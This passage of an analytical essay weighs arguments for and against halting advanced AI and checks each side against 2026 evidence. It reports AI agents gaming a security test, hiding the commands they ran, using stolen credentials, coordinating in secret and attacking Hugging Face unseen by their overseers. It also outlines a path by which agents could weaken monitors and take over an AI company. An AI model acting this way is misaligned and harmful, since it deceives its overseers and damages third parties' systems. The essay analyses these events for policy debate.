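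The manifesto's central principle is that governments should ban harmful acts and leave the technology alone. If somebody commits fraud with a program written in C++, a court punishes that person, not other C++ programmers or the language's inventor. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), a filing to the White House science office and the National Science Foundation, gives more examples. The law punishes drunk driving but allows cars, and punishes stabbing but allows kitchen knives. If carmakers had been liable for every drunk driver and bank robber, the Alliance wrote, there might be no modern car industry.

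This is a sensible way to deal with fraud, where a person commits the crime and courts are still there to punish it. It has little to do with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a company with decent intentions builds a system it can't control and no user misuses anything. The Alliance also overstates the history when it says society has *always* dealt with dangerous technology this way. Governments license drivers, set safety standards for cars, and control explosives and plutonium before anyone has been hurt.

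The Alliance objects to licensing partly on practical grounds. It describes AI as a process, a set of statistical methods ranging from something an engineer could write in one night to a billion-dollar model. Officials who tried to license all of it would end up supervising the software and formulas every company used. That would be a serious problem for a general AI licence, but Yudkowsky's plan is narrower. It targets large training runs and the chips they need, which inspectors can count.

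But a halt might not stay narrow, because the cap on computing power has to fall as training methods improve. If their efficiency doubled every year, a rule that at first affected only clusters of 1,000 chips would affect a single chip after ten years. Enforcing that would require governments to watch many ordinary computer owners, the kind of power Metzger objected to on the cryptography lists in the 1990s. No statement from him about enforcing a halt has turned up. The Alliance came closest when it called activists' proposals for slowing or stopping AI "dystopian measures". The need for such surveillance is a stronger objection to a long halt than anything in the manifesto about fraud or C++. To answer it, Yudkowsky's supporters have to show either that efficiency will stop improving or that alignment researchers will finish first.

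The Alliance argues that open-source AI avoids paying for the same work twice, because training a large model such as Meta's Llama 2 can take tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, but other people can then adapt it cheaply. It also argues that open models let engineers without rich employers take part and prevent a few companies from controlling what everyone reads. By 2025 the Alliance was worried about China, whose Qwen and DeepSeek models were popular abroad and gave answers acceptable to the Chinese Communist Party on sensitive topics. It wanted agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, to support open American models.

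It also argued that public scrutiny makes security flaws and unintended behaviour far easier to fix. This argument is well supported for ordinary software, whose source code programmers can read. A model's weights are billions of numbers whose meaning nobody can read directly, so outsiders have to find flaws by experiment. Access to the weights helps them do this, but nobody can recall the flawed copies even after a corrected version exists.

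In its March 2025 filing, the Alliance said that claims of existential danger lacked evidence and that a tiny group of safety researchers had produced mostly "rigged experiments". It also accused companies of using safety to get rules that would hold back their competitors. Companies do sometimes seek such rules, and compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, but this can't explain Yudkowsky's position, because a halt would close down the largest companies' most advanced projects first. The charge of rigging is also too broad. *Sleeper Agents*, for example, states openly that the researchers planted the model's secret. The filing came more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems.

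The Alliance opposes an international halt. It told the government not to sign AI treaties and to withdraw from any that conflict with American policy. Its chief historical example is Japan, which it says largely renounced Western technology and contact in 1603 and was helpless when Commodore Matthew Perry's ships arrived in 1853. (The main edicts closing the country came in the 1630s.) Metzger made a similar point in his op-ed, writing that "The world will not pause for us" and that China was pressing ahead at full speed.

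Japan's experience is a good reason not to give up a technology alone. MIRI agrees, which is why it wants a worldwide ban. The harder question is whether China would sign such a treaty and keep to it. The Japanese example doesn't help answer that, since no treaty bound the countries that built the steamships. If every country followed the Alliance's advice and refused to sign, each country's rivals would indeed press ahead.

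The Alliance also likes to cite nuclear power. It blames fear-driven regulation for a near halt in American plant construction lasting "well over half a century". That overstates the period, since American utilities were still finishing dozens of reactors in the 1980s, but new orders did dry up and regulation was one of the causes. A halt on AI could likewise continue after the reasons for it are gone.

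### What the Alliance has lobbied for

Most of the Alliance's campaigns have concerned much milder laws than a halt. The closest to Yudkowsky's concerns was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut the models down. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the Alliance among the bill's opponents, alongside the investment firm a16z. The governor vetoed the bill that September. In *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects*, the Alliance complained to the Justice Department about two other California laws that are unrelated to extinction, SB 942 on labelling AI-generated content and SB 1001 on bots that pose as people.

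In 2025 the Senate dropped the provision that Metzger had defended in writing. Alliance for the Future responded in *After Reconciliation* that nobody would expect each state to set its own standards for aviation safety or nuclear research. The comparison is reasonable as an argument about which level of government should make the rules. But it fits poorly with the Alliance's opposition to licensing and its view that the law should punish only misuse, because federal aviation officials must approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, and federal law requires a licence to run a research reactor.

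In comments to the White House science office that October, Alliance for the Future (2025) asked the federal government for a single national framework, more open federal data, simpler procurement and faster permits for data centers, the largest of which Yudkowsky would shut down. In January 2026 its senior fellow Neil Siefring, a former House staffer, signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), in which a group of mostly free-market organisations again asked Congress to override state laws temporarily. When President Trump announced a national AI framework, Alliance for the Future's *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* praised it for addressing "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones".

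## Where they disagree and what the evidence shows

Since Yudkowsky's TIME article and Metzger's thread appeared, AI has begun to do AI research, hundreds of AI agents have attacked a company without anyone asking them to, and a leading developer has called for a way to pause. The two men's views imply different expectations about these developments, and some of those expectations can now be checked.

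### Could one system outrun all the others?

If AI can improve itself as Yudkowsky has long expected, it should do a growing share of AI research, the research should speed up, and the first group to build such an AI should pull far ahead of the others. Metzger's thread implies that the need for chip factories, data centers and slow experiments will limit the pace while many groups advance together.

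AI has started to take over AI research. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's research. AI was doing some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

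The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic measured who leads the work and Google DeepMind measured how fast all of it gets done. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much these can differ. If AI did a fraction *p* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is only 1.35 times as fast at 26 per cent, but 10 times at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent, so most of the acceleration comes from replacing the last few per cent of human work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already faces this limit, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The calculation is only a rough guide, because Claude also helps with work that people lead and computing power for experiments would become the next bottleneck.

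The best outside check comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

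This counts against the idea that self-improvement would hardly matter for years, but it isn't foom. At twice the old rate, ten years of progress would still take five years. Progress has also sped up before without AI leading the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length.

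Google DeepMind's position may be changing. In a late November interview, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have seen a real change since October, or he may have been using the phrase loosely to mean AI that helps engineers design and debug its successors.

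So far no company has a large lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives model ratings from March, based on people's comparisons of the models' answers rather than a fixed test. Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The ratings work like chess ratings, and a gap of this size means the leader would win about 53 per cent of its comparisons with the fourth. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that in September Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of harder tasks, scoring 23 points more than Google's last model of similar rank. Google had fallen well behind and caught up in one release, as Metzger would expect.

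But a race that is close now may not stay close. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when it automates the last of its research, and its pace then rises tenfold. By the time the runner-up reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. Whether that can happen depends on how much an AI can gain from better software alone, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about that. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and is now at Google DeepMind.

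In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Kokotajlo about a "software-only singularity", in which AIs working with a fixed stock of chips might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought it 10 to 20 per cent likely within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent. Kokotajlo narrowly expects companies to fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median date is 2040. Erdil's doubts resemble Metzger's, but even Erdil sees a sizeable chance of progress much faster than the climb Metzger described.

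To settle the matter, someone would have to hold a company's computing power roughly constant, let AI run all the research, and see whether progress kept accelerating or faded. Outsiders would also need to know how many months separate the companies' best internal models. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish the share of research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. This would help, but competition discourages disclosure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

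### Can people correct failures as they appear?

Metzger's preference for gaining experience before making rules makes most sense if AI fails in small ways first and developers fix what they find. MIRI expects small failures too, but it expects the fixes to be shallow and the failures to grow as the systems become more capable. An accident alone therefore fits both views, and it matters more whether people noticed it in time and whether the next one was smaller.

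The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed it from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. On 8 July OpenAI began running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness did not let anyone in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one of them turned the store into a message board.

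Within about four hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They could have submitted it, but they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this imaginary check, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. About 1,200 used the board, and the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face mostly wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

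This can be read in a fairly comforting way. The agents wanted to pass a test, and badly made tasks had pushed them towards cheating. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a shorter summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part, and another, which had found the stolen credentials, vetoed a plan to trick people. Nobody died, and OpenAI afterwards cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers, and let outsiders examine the transcripts, which is roughly how engineers learn from a crash.

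But people did little of the correcting while it mattered, which weakens this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The activity died down when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many ended together. Agents had been using forbidden message boards in training since May, so two months of smaller failures did not prevent the large one. The break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, the end of the period the investigators were asked to examine. In Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

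Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, was much more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to catch them and gradually gain control of the company's research, while governments came to depend on the company's products.

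"Halfway" is a judgement without a scale, and every later step in her sequence requires people to keep missing what is going on. Her point about concealment is stronger. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent at some point appeared to run one command while running another. These were crude attempts aimed at the scorer, but people read the same transcripts. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, mostly on a model that had played a minor part in the incident. In the LessWrong discussion of their report, one reader pointed to a footnote in which an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was plainly malicious and deceptive. If people need AI to find out what AI did, their ability to correct it depends on whether the investigating AI is trustworthy.

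The incident also bears on the complaint that the case for doom cannot be tested. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions about today's systems that could turn out false. If a chatbot behaves well, it may, under their theory, be acting. By that reasoning, the critics write, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. They also argue that developers should get much closer to what they train for than evolution did, because training adjusts every connection in a network, whereas evolution could shape a brain only through the genome. Like some researchers who do worry about AI, they expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, leaving time to fix mistakes. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which still can't take over the world.

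Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a sound argument counts even before there are data. That is true, but it gives a believer no way to discover an error in the argument. A better reply is that part of the theory makes predictions about weaker systems. MIRI's argument implies that persistent agents with ordinary aims will gather resources, get around controls and hide what they are doing when doing so helps, and such agents did all three in July 2026.

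However, this confirms MIRI's claims about how AIs will pursue goals, but not its claims about which goals they will have. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which is close to what training rewards, and Barnett and colleagues had named this kind of cheating as one of the most plausible future risks. Nothing in the incident shows that a more capable successor would want something incompatible with human life. The middle period that Barnett and colleagues predicted has arrived, and the open question is how well people are using it. Both sides could record predictions of what the next generation of agents will do when a task is impossible and nobody seems to be watching. Rarer and smaller incidents as agents improve, caught within hours, would support Metzger's side, while increasingly large incidents that people learn of later would support Yudkowsky's.

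Metzger has not developed an account of how order might be kept among many powerful AI systems, but Mark Miller, a computer scientist and another former Extropian, has. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), written with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson, Miller treats civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, made up of many parties who cooperate voluntarily and check one another. AI systems could join it as new participants. He sees the main danger as one party gaining control of everything, and the remedy as keeping power dispersed and making computers much more secure.

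The July attack supports the second half of that remedy. The agents could talk to one another because the package store was never designed to keep its users apart, and Miller has spent much of his career on ways to give programs only the access they need. The attack also casts some doubt on the first half, because more than a thousand separate agents, which Miller might have hoped would check one another, formed a coalition within days. They were mostly copies of one model working on the same problem. Systems from rival companies might behave differently, though they could also find common interests.

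### Could governments enforce a halt, and at what price?

Yudkowsky's side expects a halt to be enforceable because the most capable AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, describes the technical means. Governments would track and confine the chips, check what the chips are computing, and protect model weights and research secrets from theft. These measures are easier to start while the chips are still concentrated in a few places.

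MIRI's draft agreement, published the same year, shows how strict the rules would have to be. It would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach that limit. Someone who secretly linked ten such clusters could reach it in six months. Inspectors could probably find a data center that draws as much power as a town, but 160 chips spread over ten rented offices would be much harder to find. The Alliance's fear of intrusive policing is most persuasive in cases like this.

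If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model and open-weight models are only months behind, governments have only those months to act. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent in Stanford HAI's comparison, a wider gap than the 0.5 per cent of August 2024 but still a small one. Once open models have the ability, a ban on training would no longer stop people from getting it. Control over chips would still limit the scale of use, since running hundreds of agents at once takes far more hardware than running one. But governments would then have to police how people use AI as well as how companies train it.

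How well a halt works also depends on whether one system could pull ahead of the others. If Kokotajlo is right that better software alone can produce an intelligence explosion, the danger is close and a cap on chips would not reliably prevent it. The cap would work well if Erdil is right that progress needs much more hardware, but there would be less hurry to impose it. A halt is therefore hardest to enforce in the case Yudkowsky's supporters think most urgent, which is a reason to start early, though Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty.

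In 2026 part of the industry moved partway towards Yudkowsky's position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI is speeding up the company's own work, and The Next Web reports that it calls for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced development. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises the three futures behind the call. Progress might stall, which Anthropic considers unlikely. AI might make companies of 100 people as productive as companies of 10,000 while humans still choose the direction, which is the path Anthropic thinks it is on. Or AI might take over its own improvement completely. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a related statement, *Pacing the frontier*. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the statement calls for an international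 effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools.

Anthropic asks for much less than MIRI's halt, but both proposals need ways to verify that nobody is cheating. The Alliance could reply that a pause would suit a company near the front of the race, but verification would be useful whatever Anthropic's motives. Governments could test the methods before committing to anything. They could have one team hide a cluster of known size, ask another to find it, and publish how often the inspectors succeed. A high success rate would answer much of the practical objection, but frequent failures would seriously weaken MIRI's plan.

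A halt that worked would still have drawbacks, and Max More has argued this more fully than Metzger. Under his proactionary principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should count what people lose by going without it. He applied the principle in *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress* (2023), where he opposed a moratorium. For someone who hopes AI will help defeat ageing, each year of delay means the deaths of many people who might have lived.

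A simple calculation illustrates that objection, though it isn't a forecast. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent. Suppose that AI, if it didn't kill everyone, would end all death the moment it arrived. Then a one-year delay would allow 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only people now alive, the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it allowed if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points.

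The assumption is very generous to More's side. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point would fall to 0.075 percentage points, and it would fall much further if the sum included the future generations who would never exist after an extinction. Even under the generous assumption, somebody who puts the chance of doom at 5 per cent should accept a year's delay if it removes a sixth of that risk. If they put the chance at half a per cent, they should refuse, because removing the whole risk would still fall short of the break-even point.

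A long halt is harder to justify. At the same death rate, about 30 per cent of the people now alive would die during a forty-year halt, and the real figure would be higher because they would be growing older. MIRI, which puts the risk above 90 per cent, could still justify the halt if it lowered the risk to 10 per cent. If forty years of research lowered it only to 70 per cent, the halt would, on this count, lose more lives than it saved.
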